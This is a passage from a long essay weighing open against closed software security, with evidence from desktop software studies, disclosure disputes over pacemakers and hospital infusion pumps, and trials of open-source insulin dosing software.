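| Outlook Express 6 / Thunderbird 1 | 23 / 110 | 121 / 14 | 39% / 47% | 65% / 5% |
| IIS 5 / Apache 2 (web servers) | 83 / 80 | 41 / 41 | 36% / 19% | 48% / 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 / OpenOffice 2 | 99 / 19 | 19 / 63 | 68% / 63% | 4% / 21% |
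| Windows XP / Debian 3.1 | 297 / 207 | 9 / 6 | 58% / 23% | 31% / 14% |

The two browsers are a particularly good match because they came out within a week of each other in October 2006. Firefox had more than twice as many known flaws, but Internet Explorer had more known flaws without a patch, 49 against 34. Which browser looks safer therefore depends on whether patched flaws are counted.

Across all the packages, the typical share of flaws scoring 7 or more was 46% for closed products and 30% for open ones. Schryen's test gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. The usual cut-off is 5%, so he reported no significant difference. A second test, on the products' median severity scores (6.8 for closed and 5.7 for open), gave a p-value of 0.11.

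These results are compatible with Anderson's theorem, but also with a moderate advantage for open software. A test on 17 packages can easily miss a real difference, and both comparisons lean toward open software.

Open packages also did better on patching. The typical one had 17.6% of its known flaws unpatched, against 30.4% for closed packages. Schryen concluded that the two kinds did not differ significantly here either, though he reported no statistical test. He argued that patching depends mainly on each maker's policy. Six of the nine closed products came from Microsoft, which had left 4% of the flaws in Office unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer. Apple, another closed maker, had left 7% unpatched in its operating system. With so few companies, it is hard to separate the effect of closed code from the habits of one firm.

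*Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) found that flaws were discovered more often in the open product in half the cases, with no difference in the rest. Detection bias could explain this, since more people may have searched the open products.

Other research suggests that searching for flaws matters a great deal. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Smith and colleagues, 2010) studied how long popular open and closed programs lasted after release before someone disclosed a first flaw. It concluded that this time depended much more on factors outside the software than on the software's properties.

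### When attackers strike

Schryen's counts of flaws and patches don't show whether anyone was attacked. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College tried to measure attacks directly. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he used two years of intrusion-detection data, with 400 million alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. He classified the software behind each flaw as open or closed source. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed-source software, and the attempts eventually spread about 50% more widely.

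His paper, presented in 2010, is the best evidence in this literature that openness helps attackers. In an immediate response, *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, dave (2010) of the security company Immunity argued that the conclusions needed much more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them. Alert counts are easy to distort. A single heavily exploited flaw in a popular program can account for a large share of alerts, and an attempt that sets off an alert may not have succeeded.

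Even if the result is right, it is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem is about finding unknown flaws and Ransbotham studied flaws that were already public. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham separates the two stages himself. Before release, many readers may find and remove flaws, which could make open software more secure. After release, attackers can read the code to work out the best way to exploit a disclosed flaw.

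His findings are therefore a warning about the period between disclosure and patching. A three-day head start for attackers makes little difference to a user whose computer installs the patch in a month, since attackers have plenty of time either way. It could matter more to a company that patches within a week. For a pacemaker patient whose next appointment is in three months, the head start is trivial, but a 50% increase in the number of targets that attackers try would matter.

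### How long flaws survive

Even if attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws, it still matters how quickly the number of remaining flaws falls. Under the formula K/t, the failure rate falls steadily but slowly. Going from 10,000 hours of testing to 20,000 halves the rate, and halving it again takes another 20,000 hours.

Ozment and Schechter's data from OpenBSD roughly follow this pattern. Of the flaws already in the code when the study began, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, in a project known for its attention to security. Only one of the seven statistical models the researchers tried fitted the data well, and in that model the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, much as in Anderson's formula. According to that model, people had found about two-thirds of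 the old flaws by the end of the study.

The decline could also have happened because people lost interest in the old code. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, for how long, or how skilled they were. Schryen's data are also less encouraging. In 12 of his 17 packages, flaws became public at a steady rate, as Rescorla had suggested they might.

Later work supports the finding that old code improves. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with time, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) makes a similar point about the earlier study, that new code keeps adding flaws even as flaws are found less often in old code.

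Flaws can last for years even in code that anyone can read. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first release containing a flaw to the first release without it. The average ranged from 847 to 1,473 days across different collections of open-source packages, and flaws were lasting longer than they used to.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. Outside researchers did not get access, and Chinese firms were barred. This was close to an experiment on the value of inside testing, because the makers' t in the theorem suddenly rose while almost everyone else's stayed the same.

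Mosk found that the average firm with access went from publishing about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff to 32. Its total disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms. This supports the makers' claim that insiders with good tools can find many flaws without outside help. It also means that these firms, some of the best-resourced in the world, had been shipping products with many serious flaws that their earlier testing had missed.

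The data on attacks are harder to interpret. The share of the firms' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk attributes this mainly to firms finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and it should have fallen if the firms had been removing the flaws that attackers were about to use. Attackers may have had many other flaws to use, as in Anderson's example of a system with a million of them, or the effect may take longer than a few months to appear.

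### From desktop software to firmware

Anderson suggested studying code that had split into an open version and a closed one. Both would start with the same K, so any later difference would be due to openness or its side effects. Nobody appears to have done this for medical device or car firmware.

One obstacle is that researchers struggle to obtain firmware. *SysFuSS* (2026) explains that flaws in firmware are hard to track because the source code is seldom public, outsiders can see little of what the program is doing, and its behaviour depends on the hardware around it. *Mens Sana In Corpore Sano* (Helmke, Padilla and Aschenbruck, 2025) reports that samples are hard to collect because makers encrypt the files or keep them proprietary, and copyright law makes it difficult for researchers to share the ones they have.

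Closed firmware also often contains open code. *AutoFirm* (2024), a large study of internet-connected devices, found that firmware files had an average of about 2.3 known flaws from reused software libraries. The lock gives little protection against attacks on those flaws, since an attacker can look up the library and its published flaws. The device's owner may have no easy way to learn which version is inside. A device like this has a high λ for the maker's own code and a λ close to 1 for the rest.

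The evidence on home routers, which are easier to study than implants, is mixed. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) notes that OpenWrt, open-source firmware for routers, lacks automatic updates and any protection against reinstalling an old, flawed version. Commercial makers such as Cisco and TP-Link generally provide both. This gives closed products an advantage, because a patch protects only the people who install it. But makers of closed routers vary a lot. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, compared seven brands and found that AVM did better than the others on most aspects of security. It also judged that routers in general needed much more work to be as secure as desktop computers and servers. Both findings fit Schryen's view that the maker's policy matters more than whether the code is open.

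Pacemakers and infusion pumps differ from desktop software in ways that affect whether Anderson's theorem applies. Anderson thought dozens of known flaws per product were enough for his averages to hold. The Abbott pacemaker advisory listed three, and with so few, luck and the severity of a single flaw can matter more than any average. Researchers also have to buy a device and learn its hardware before testing it, so outsiders spend few hours on testing. If the law or the price deters one researcher, that may remove a large share of outside testing.

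Repairs are also slower, so more of the danger falls after disclosure, when Ransbotham's results favour secrecy. But his attackers could reach thousands of servers over the internet, while somebody exploiting the worst Abbott flaw had to be near the patient. His method also depends on a record of attempted attacks. SecureWorks had one for its clients' networks, but a similar record would be hard to compile for implants.

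## Pacemakers: what outsiders found in closed implants

No pacemaker on the market appears to have code that anyone can inspect, so nobody can compare closed implants with open ones. Outsiders' findings are still evidence about the makers' claim that their own testing is good enough.

Doctors adjust an implant with a programmer, a computer in the clinic that communicates with the implant by radio. Many patients also keep a monitor at home, which collects readings from the implant and sends them to the maker's network for the clinic to see. Researchers have found flaws in every part of this system. Flaws in an implant or programmer can affect treatment directly, while flaws in a monitor mostly expose data.

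### Implants that accepted commands from strangers

*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) seems to be the earliest thorough public study of a real device. The nine researchers, one of them a practising cardiologist, examined a single Medtronic defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. They had no design documents and worked out part of its radio protocol from the signals.

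The researchers found that an unauthorised person near the patient could read the patient's name and diagnosis, change the settings, turn off treatment, or make the device deliver a shock. They might also be able to run down the battery. The researchers tested at distances of up to several centimetres and did not try to extend the range. They left out details that would help an attacker and proposed defences, including an alarm that sounds when somebody communicates with the implant. They also acknowledged a recurring problem with these devices. In an emergency, hospital staff may need to adjust the implant of a patient they have never met, so a strict check on who is sending commands could lead to the patient's death.

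A similar weakness later turned up in many more models. In March 2019 the US government published an advisory on Conexus, a radio system that Medtronic used in 19 lines of implanted defibrillators. According to CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, Conexus did not encrypt its messages or check who was sending them. Someone at short range could change the implant's memory and so affect how it worked, but only while its radio was on. Outside the clinic, the radio was on only for brief periods. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which is rated critical. People from a security company, two universities and a hospital reported it.

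Patches arrived a few models at a time, and patients had to visit a clinic to get them. Some lines, such as Concerto and Virtuoso, still had no patch when CISA last updated the advisory, more than a year after first publishing it.

According to Citeline's *Heartburn*, Medtronic responded that it had been aware of the issue and had seen no attack or injury. It is unclear how long it had known. If its own engineers found the flaw, their testing had worked and the delay came in deciding what to do and getting a patch to patients. Halperin and colleagues had shown eleven years earlier what could happen when a Medtronic defibrillator accepted commands from a stranger.

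### The St. Jude dispute

The best-known dispute over implants began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters made public MedSec's findings about heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec is the firm that found the pacemaker flaws described earlier. The disclosure was unusual because Muddy Waters is a short seller, an investment firm that makes money when a company's share price falls. The Washington Times (2017) reported that St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota.

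St. Jude had some reason to complain. People who profit from alarm have a motive to exaggerate, and patients heard about the alleged flaws months before they could get a patch. St. Jude announced a recall that October, but it was for a defect that drained batteries, so it did not settle whether the alleged flaws were real.

But regulators later found that at least some of the flaws MedSec reported in St. Jude's devices were real and serious, though their findings didn't vindicate everything in the Muddy Waters report. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and soon released the first of two software updates. In April the FDA criticised the devices' security, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FDA approves cybersecurity patch for vulnerable pacemakers* (2017), and in August it announced new firmware for the pacemakers. According to CISA, another outside firm checked that the firmware addressed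 the flaws MedSec had found.

The firmware arrived about a year after the report. It limited the commands a pacemaker would accept by radio and protected the battery against repeated requests to wake up. In Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017), Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the recall the first of its kind to affect implanted devices.

Doctors then had to decide whether to install the update in 465,000 patients in the United States. Besides the small chance of total failure, it could erase the pacemaker's settings or switch the device to a backup mode. The FDA told doctors to discuss the update at each patient's next regular visit, as the American Hospital Association (2017) reported, and neither the agency nor Abbott recommended removing the devices. That advice makes sense only if they thought an attack in the meantime was unlikely.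 For some patients, installing the update may have been more dangerous than leaving the flaw in place. If one update in 50,000 disabled the pacemaker (an invented figure), updating everyone would disable about nine, while nobody knew of any patient injured by an attacker.

### Equipment bought on eBay

The studies of Medtronic and St. Jude devices did not establish whether other makers had better security. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts of WhiteScope, a security company, compared four major makers, without naming them, in *Security Evaluation of the Implantable Cardiac Device Ecosystem Architecture and Implementation Interdependencies* (2017). They described implants, home monitors and seven programmers.

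The researchers bought this equipment on eBay, although makers are supposed to control who gets it. Quartz's *Pacemakers have thousands of vulnerabilities hackers can exploit, study finds* reports that they saw prices of $500 to $3,000 for a programmer, $15 to $300 for a monitor and $200 to $3,000 for a pacemaker. No maker had encrypted or disguised the firmware in its home monitors. The technical protection was therefore weak against anybody with a few thousand dollars and the right skills, and much of what kept outsiders away was copyright law and the makers' control of sales.

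The study's most widely quoted result is that the pacemaker programmers contained more than 8,000 known flaws in third-party libraries, which are ready-made code from elsewhere that developers build into their own products. The count covers one programmer from each maker.

| Maker | Third-party libraries | Libraries with known flaws | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 201 | 74 | 2,354 |
| Two | 47 | 39 | 3,715 |
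| Three | 77 | 51 | 1,954 |
| Four | 21 | 10 | 642 |

The total of 8,665 counts entries on public lists of flaws for the libraries concerned, not ways to harm a patient. A flaw in code for opening image files is no use to an attacker if the pacemaker programmer never opens an image, and many other flaws would only crash the machine or reveal data. An attacker would also need access to the programmer. Rios and Butts wrote that a single weakness could seldom affect a patient's care, and that an attacker would often have to get past several protections.

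The flaw counts also can't be used to rank the makers, because they depend on which libraries a company chose and how thoroughly other people had searched them. The second maker had far more known flaws than the first, even though it used less than a quarter as many libraries. The better evidence about the makers is that half of the 346 libraries had known flaws that anyone could have looked up, and the makers had still not updated the software.

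Rios and Butts also found that none of the programmers asked for a password. Anyone who switched one on could adjust any implant it supported, and the implant did not check whether that person was authorised. This was partly deliberate, to allow quick treatment. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, predicted that if doctors needed a password, they would write it on a note and stick it to the machine. Other safeguards are possible. For example, the researchers suggested that implants could accept changes to treatment only in a session started with a programmer held close to the patient.

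One pacemaker programmer bought from an auction site still held real patients' names, social security numbers and treatment records. Their private data had been exposed without any attack.

The results were similar for all four makers, so it is unlikely that one careless company explains them. But the similarity also supports an argument for secrecy. Rios and Butts warned that publishing a flaw in one maker's product might expose the same flaw in the others, and urged careful thought before any disclosure. They reported the specific flaws to the US government and left them out of the published study.

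### Three years to repair a programmer

Rios and Butts had meanwhile begun a long argument with Medtronic about flaws in one of its programmers, the CareLink 2090, and in the network that supplied its software. They told the company about the flaws in January 2017, according to CyberScoop.

The first public advisory came 13 months later from ICS-CERT, the US government team that then handled such reports. *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* (2018) rated the two flaws medium severity (4.9 and 4.8) and stated that nobody could exploit them remotely. Medtronic had concluded that its existing protections were sufficient and that there were no new safety risks, and it planned no product update.

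The researchers disagreed, and in August 2018 they demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference that someone could alter a pacemaker programmer to make life-threatening changes to treatment. Naked Security counted 570 days since their first report. The researchers complained of 18 months of "unresponsiveness, technical inefficiencies and misleading reactions". Medtronic replied that the process had taken longer than anyone wanted because it had to coordinate with WhiteScope, ICS-CERT and the FDA.

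Medtronic changed its assessment in October after a further review with the FDA and the two researchers. It acknowledged in *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018) that an attacker might exploit some of the flaws remotely and that this could harm a patient. The company disconnected the programmers from the network and had its representatives update them by hand. DAIC (2018), a cardiology magazine, reported that the FDA had confirmed that an unauthorised user could change what the programmer did. Medtronic restored the connection in January 2020, three years after the first report.

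Some of this delay is understandable. According to Naked Security, the researchers supplied a working demonstration only in March 2018, about a week after the first advisory, so Medtronic had not seen it when it judged the flaws harmless. The company also told HIPAA Journal that it must validate each patch and wait for regulators to review it. But neither reason fully explains the first 13 months, and Medtronic acknowledged that its initial responses had been too slow, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic cuts cyber access to vulnerable devices*.

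The case also shows that severity scores can understate a risk. In the spring of 2018, the official advisory listed two flaws as medium severity and as requiring physical access to the machine. The estimate rose because outsiders kept working on a problem that the maker regarded as settled. If they had stopped in February, the flaws would have stayed on record as medium severity, and the closed product would have looked safer than it was.

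Outside reports also led Medtronic to examine its own products more closely. In December 2018, Rios and Butts reported that someone with physical control of an older programmer could access patient records. Medtronic then did its own search and found similar flaws in two newer models, according to its *CareLink™ 9790, CareLink™ 2090, and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018). Its engineers were able to find such flaws, but did so only after outsiders had told them what to look for.

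### A researcher investigates her own pacemaker

Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher, had lived with a pacemaker for four years when she began studying its security in 2015. She explains in mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers* that the German manufacturer, BIOTRONIK, was not open about its security practices and used its own unpublished protocols. She decided she could learn whether her implant was safe only by examining the equipment, so she bought used home monitors on eBay and recruited volunteers. Her employer, the research institute SINTEF, later provided some money, and students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology did much of the work for their master's theses.

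The first thesis examined software for BIOTRONIK's programmer. BIOTRONIK (2019) objected that the students had tested a version from February 2011, so their results did not cover protections the company had added since. This is a reasonable objection to using the thesis as evidence about current products, but it is less reassuring if clinics still use the old version.

Two other students, Guillaume Bour and Anniken Wium Lie, then found five flaws in a home monitor. The flaws put the monitor's passwords and patients' medical data at risk, and CISA's *BIOTRONIK CardioMessenger II* scored them between 4.3 and 4.6. SINTEF's *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020) adds that BIOTRONIK had not properly retired old monitors, which could still be used to contact its servers. BIOTRONIK did not issue a patch, explaining in its *Vulnerability Disclosure* that it no longer sold the model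 and that no monitor, old or new, could change how an implant worked.

The researchers and the company discussed each flaw, which Moe says took more than a year. By the end she was satisfied that the flaws were very unlikely to harm a patient, although she remained unhappy about how the monitor protected her data. This is the strongest example in the makers' favour, because BIOTRONIK had deliberately kept the monitor from controlling the implant, which limited the damage when other protections failed. But Moe could be confident of this without taking the company's word for it only because her team had examined the monitor and BIOTRONIK had then answered detailed questions.

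In October 2026, *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reported that two more students, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, had taken control of the firmware in a BIOTRONIK pacemaker that had once been implanted in Moe. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*, identifies it as an Evia DR-T and writes that it did not check whether anyone changing its settings or firmware had permission. The attacks worked only from close by, so they don't contradict BIOTRONIK's statement that nobody can send commands to its implants remotely. But they do show that the reassuring result for the monitor did not extend to the implant.

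BIOTRONIK could again point out that the product is not new. But age is a weaker defence for implants than for office software, because patients keep a pacemaker for years and can't replace it without surgery.

### Old flaws in new advisories

Even a modest kind of flaw can persist for years, as in Medtronic's home monitors. In 2018, CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink 24950 Patient Monitor* described flaws in one model, including passwords stored in a form that an attacker could recover. In 2025, Ethan Morchy of the security firm Somerset Recon and Carl Mann, an independent researcher, reported more flaws in that model and a related one. One of these again involved recoverable passwords, and Lutra Security's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor Data Encryption Weakness* (2026) gives it a severity score of 6.8.

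Medtronic (2025) called the findings low-risk because an attacker would have to tamper with the monitor physically and could not harm a patient directly. It began sending out patches in June 2025 and released the last in May 2026. Its final bulletin lists a flaw that dates from 2018. These monitors update themselves when they are plugged in and online, which makes them much easier to patch than an implant. The danger of updating therefore can't explain such a long delay. More likely, the flaw seemed too minor to be urgent.

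Together, these cases are strong evidence against the claim that closed implants had only a few mild flaws. Over 18 years, researchers found that products from several makers lacked checks on who was sending commands. These omissions were basic, and the makers' own engineers were well placed to notice them. The cases can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers choose what to study and rarely publish when they find nothing. An open pacemaker might have lacked some of the same checks, since its designers would also have had to allow for emergencies.

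### No known injuries

None of these flaws is known to have injured anyone. Halperin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that, to their knowledge, no malicious attack had harmed a patient with an implant. *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Brennan, 2018) reported no known harm from the flaws in Medtronic's programmers, and the company says it has seen no malicious use of the flaws in its monitors.

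CISA's advisory on the BIOTRONIK monitor uses the agency's usual wording: "no known public exploits specifically target these vulnerabilities". This means only that CISA knew of no tools or code in public circulation for using these flaws, and it leaves open whether anyone had been attacked.

This record gives limited support to both sides. Some Conexus defibrillators had no patch more than a year after the advisory, but no injury is known to have followed, which counts somewhat against makers' fear that publication would lead to attacks. Secrecy about the flaws' existence can't explain the lack of known injuries, though researchers may have helped by withholding details. But if attackers weren't using these flaws before publication either, finding and fixing them may not have prevented any injuries so far. In the earlier inequality, both S, the harm from secret attacks, and D, the harm after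 publication, appear to have been small.

A simpler explanation is that few people want to attack a pacemaker. In most of these cases the attacker would have needed special equipment and would have had to get close to a particular patient, with little prospect of making money. The same reasoning doesn't apply to attacks on the manufacturers. Underhill (2026) reported in *Boston Scientific Cyberattack Disrupts Operations Worldwide* that an August 2026 cyberattack on Boston Scientific, which also makes heart implants, disrupted its operations and its shipments of medical devices worldwide.

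## Infusion pumps: closed hospital pumps and open-source insulin dosing

Infusion pumps allow a rough comparison of closed and open software that pacemakers do not. The pumps that hospitals use to deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream run closed software, while some people with type 1 diabetes control their insulin pumps with dosing software whose code anyone can read. Counting the flaws in each would prove little, because the two kinds of pump do different jobs in different places. But their histories show how one maker of closed pumps responded to outsiders, and whether published code can safely control a treatment that could kill the patient if it went wrong.

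### The warnings about Hospira's pumps

In May 2014, Billy Rios, who later co-wrote WhiteScope's study of pacemaker equipment, told the US Department of Homeland Security about flaws in Hospira's LifeCare PCA3, a hospital pump that delivers anaesthetics and other drugs. According to Threatpost's *Many Drug Pumps Open to Variety of Security Flaws*, he also urged Hospira to check whether its other models had the same flaws. He says he heard five months later that the company was "not interested in verifying that other pumps are vulnerable".

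In April 2015, nearly a year after Rios's private report, another researcher, Jeremy Richards, published the same flaws. BBC's *Hospital drug pumps are hackable, experts warn* quoted him calling the PCA3 "the least secure IP-enabled device I've ever touched in my life". Official warnings followed within weeks. CISA's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015), an advisory dated 5 May, described two flaws with severity scores of 10.0 and 7.6. An attacker could use them to remotely change the pump's settings, including its drug library, which holds the upper and lower dose limits for each drug.

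Hospira replied that nobody could operate the pump remotely, because a clinician has to stand beside it and enter the dose. This is a safeguard, but it is weaker if someone has altered the dose limits in the drug library. A nurse who types ten times the intended dose relies on those limits to catch the mistake.

The FDA took a more serious view. On 13 May, its *Vulnerabilities of Hospira LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5 Infusion Pump Systems* (2015) warned hospitals that an unauthorised person could reach these pumps remotely and change the dose. The agency said it knew of no patient harmed and no unauthorised access. The government added further published flaws, which Hospira had confirmed, in ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2015).

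Rios had meanwhile bought and tested other Hospira pumps. On 8 June he announced that several models, including the Plum A+ and the Symbiq, used the same communications software as the PCA3 and had the same flaws. *Security Researcher Says Additional Hospira Infusion Pumps Vulnerable to Hacking* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that the FDA had asked him to withhold this information. He refused because he believed that Hospira would not acknowledge the problem and that hospitals deserved to know immediately.

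Hospira told the BBC that an attacker would first have to get through several layers of the hospital's network security. It also said that there had been no security breaches of its devices in a clinical setting (Vanian, 2015, *Security researcher claims he can hack into IV drug pumps*). The FDA had said only that it was not aware of any. Hospira could be sure of its stronger claim only if hospitals had reliable ways to detect a breach.

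The government's next advisory, ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities* (2015), scored the severity of seven flaws, rating two of them 10.0. Hospira had not confirmed everything Rios reported about the Plum A+, but the government published the unconfirmed claims as a precaution. It also warned that tools for exploiting some of the flaws were already public. Hospira said its new model, the Plum 360, had a different design and did not have these flaws.

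On 31 July the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq. Its *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) reports that Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that someone could control the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. The agency again knew of no injuries or unauthorised access. According to Finkle's *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps* (2015), it had never before advised hospitals to stop using a device because of a security flaw.

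Hospitals that still had the pump could disconnect it from the network until they replaced it. But staff would then have to update the drug library on every pump by hand, which the FDA warned was slow and prone to error. As with the Abbott pacemakers, protecting the device carried its own risk to patients. Hospira offered an update that closed some of the ways into the pump, and a spokesperson said only a "limited number of sites" still used it, according to HIPAA Journal's *Hospital Drug Pump Hacking Risk Discovered*.

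The number of pumps with these flaws is unclear. The BBC, citing the company's website, reported that hospitals worldwide had more than 400,000 Hospira pumps, but that figure was for 2007 and covered every model. The government advisories say only that hospitals around the world used the affected pumps.

### Would Hospira have acted without an outsider?

Rios's private report probably prompted at least some of Hospira's work on the LifeCare pump's flaws, although Threatpost reported that nothing ever came of it. The government had been working with Hospira on the flaws since Rios reported them, and by May 2015 the company had developed a new version of the pump that addressed them, which the FDA was reviewing. But a year after the report, the new version still had no release date.

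Hospitals also had to wait a year for a warning, and they got it only because Richards had published. In its advisory, CISA gives the public disclosures as the reason for issuing it. Hospitals could have isolated their pumps from other computers in 2014 if anyone had told them to. Warning them didn't require new software, so the makers' usual defence, that medical software takes a long time to test and approve, does little to justify the delay.

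The record is less clear about who found the flaws in the Symbiq. Finkle reported that the authorities had relied on Rios's research, but ICS-CERT credited Hospira with identifying flaws and another outsider, Kyle Kamke, with finding one more. If Hospira found most of them, its engineers were capable of the check that Rios had requested a year earlier, much as Medtronic's engineers were capable of checking its pacemaker programmers.

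The FDA's advice on the Symbiq probably had less effect than the headlines suggested. Hospira had announced in 2013, before Rios's report, that it would retire the pump, and it planned to remove the last ones from the market by December 2015, so the advice brought the pump's removal forward by five months at most. It may have had more effect on sales of used pumps, since the FDA also warned hospitals not to buy them from other sellers.

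Hospira would probably have repaired the LifeCare pump after a private report, but there is little sign that it would have warned hospitals or checked its other models without public pressure. There is no public evidence that it was looking for these flaws before Rios reported them.

The case also bears on Rescorla's question of whether two people are likely to find the same flaw. Rios and Richards found the same flaws within about a year of each other. Both were researchers, and the usual rate can't be inferred from one example, but the flaws would still have become public in April 2015 if Rios had never disclosed them.

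When Richards published the flaws in one model, he also exposed other pumps that shared its software, and their owners had no warning. Rios and Butts later described this danger in their pacemaker study. But by June, anybody who had read Richards's work could have bought another Hospira pump and checked it, as Rios did. Keeping quiet about the other models at that point would have left their owners uninformed and protected them only slightly.

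### Later findings in hospital devices

Outsiders later found flaws in other companies' pumps. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Warns Of Hacking Threat From Hospira's Symbiq* links to a later report on the Medfusion 4000, a wireless syringe pump made by Smiths Medical. After an outsider told the company about several flaws, it brought in the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security, which alerted hospitals. Flaws in Fresenius Kabi's Agilia system became public in 2021, and the company had corrected versions to offer. Both companies seem to have handled the reports better than Hospira, so outsiders do not always have to force a manufacturer to act. But in both cases the flaws were in closed products already on sale.

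A dispute in 2025 concerned the CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. On 30 January the US government warned that the monitor contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a device. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* explains that the backdoor might let someone change the monitor's configuration remotely. A monitor gives no drugs, but wrong readings could lead doctors and nurses to make dangerous decisions.

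Claroty, which sells security products for connected devices, examined the same monitor and disagreed. It concluded that the suspicious function resulted from insecure design rather than malicious intent. According to SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*, Claroty still considered the monitor a danger to patients' data.

The dispute was about intent, which is hard to judge from firmware because a careless engineer and a dishonest one can write the same code. Contec's design documents and internal messages might have settled the matter, but outsiders can't get those by taking a device apart. Published source code would not necessarily have settled it, but it would have let more people check both accounts.

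CISA recommended that hospitals take the monitors off the network, and that immediate advice applied whether or not the maker intended the flaw. Intent matters more when a hospital decides whether to install the maker's patch. Installing it is reasonable if the maker was careless, but the hospital should hesitate if the maker planted a backdoor.

An anonymous researcher had reported the first three flaws to the government, and Claroty later reported a fourth. Claroty had demonstrated an attack on the monitor at its own conference in 2022, more than two years before the official warning. Other companies sold the monitor under their own names, so a hospital could own one without realising that a warning about Contec applied to it.

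### Insulin dosing from published code

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to stay alive. Too much causes dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. In an automated system, a sensor worn on the body measures glucose, software predicts how the level will change, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. A software error can therefore injure someone even without an attacker.

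Companies that sell these systems keep the dosing algorithms as trade secrets, according to a 2023 article abstract on a Stanford Health Care page. Patients and volunteers built their own versions and published the code, so anyone can read how the programs calculate a dose. The best known are OpenAPS; AndroidAPS, which runs on Android phones; and Loop, which Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb first developed.

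The best test of such a system is CREATE, a randomised trial at several centres with 97 participants, 48 of them children aged 7 to 15. One group used a modified version of AndroidAPS running the standard OpenAPS algorithm, along with a glucose sensor and a pump not yet on the market. The control group had a pump and a sensor but no open-source system to automate doses. The main measure was the share of time each person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre during the last two weeks of a 24-week period.

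| Group | People | Time in range at the start | Time in range at 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source dosing | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, people using the open-source system spent 14 percentage points more of their time in the target range (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more each day. The benefit was similar for children and adults. Two people in the open-source group withdrew because of connection problems.

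Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare accidents. The 44 people in the open-source group used the system for a combined total of about 20 years. Even with no severe events in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one per seven years of use.

CREATE shows that published dosing software can work well, but not that publishing the code made it better, because the control group did not use a closed automated system. The evidence comparing open-source and closed systems is weaker. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study of 68 people, 30 using open-source systems and 38 using Medtronic's closed 670G. After six months, the open-source users were in the target glucose range 78.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the 670G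 users. But the study did not assign people to systems at random, and patients who set up their own system may be unusually skilled at managing their diabetes.

A randomised trial avoids that problem, but the one discussed in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) had only 20 participants and four-week treatment periods. Wilkinson and de Bock judged its results for AndroidAPS similar to those of commercial systems. The largest study here, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), followed 558 people who started using Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but the study had no comparison group, and the research team included staff of Tidepool, a nonprofit that was developing its own version of Loop. Overall, open-source dosing seems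 to control blood sugar about as well as closed dosing, and possibly better for the people who choose it.

None of these studies measured resistance to attack. Time in range depends on how well the algorithm predicts glucose, and a system could predict glucose very well while still accepting unauthorized commands. No public study appears to have compared how well open and closed insulin dosing systems resist attacks by equally skilled testers.

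Each system was also only partly open. Patients in CREATE used a manufacturer's pump and sensor with the public algorithm, so the results are not evidence about a fully inspectable device.

### Tidepool Loop reaches the regulator

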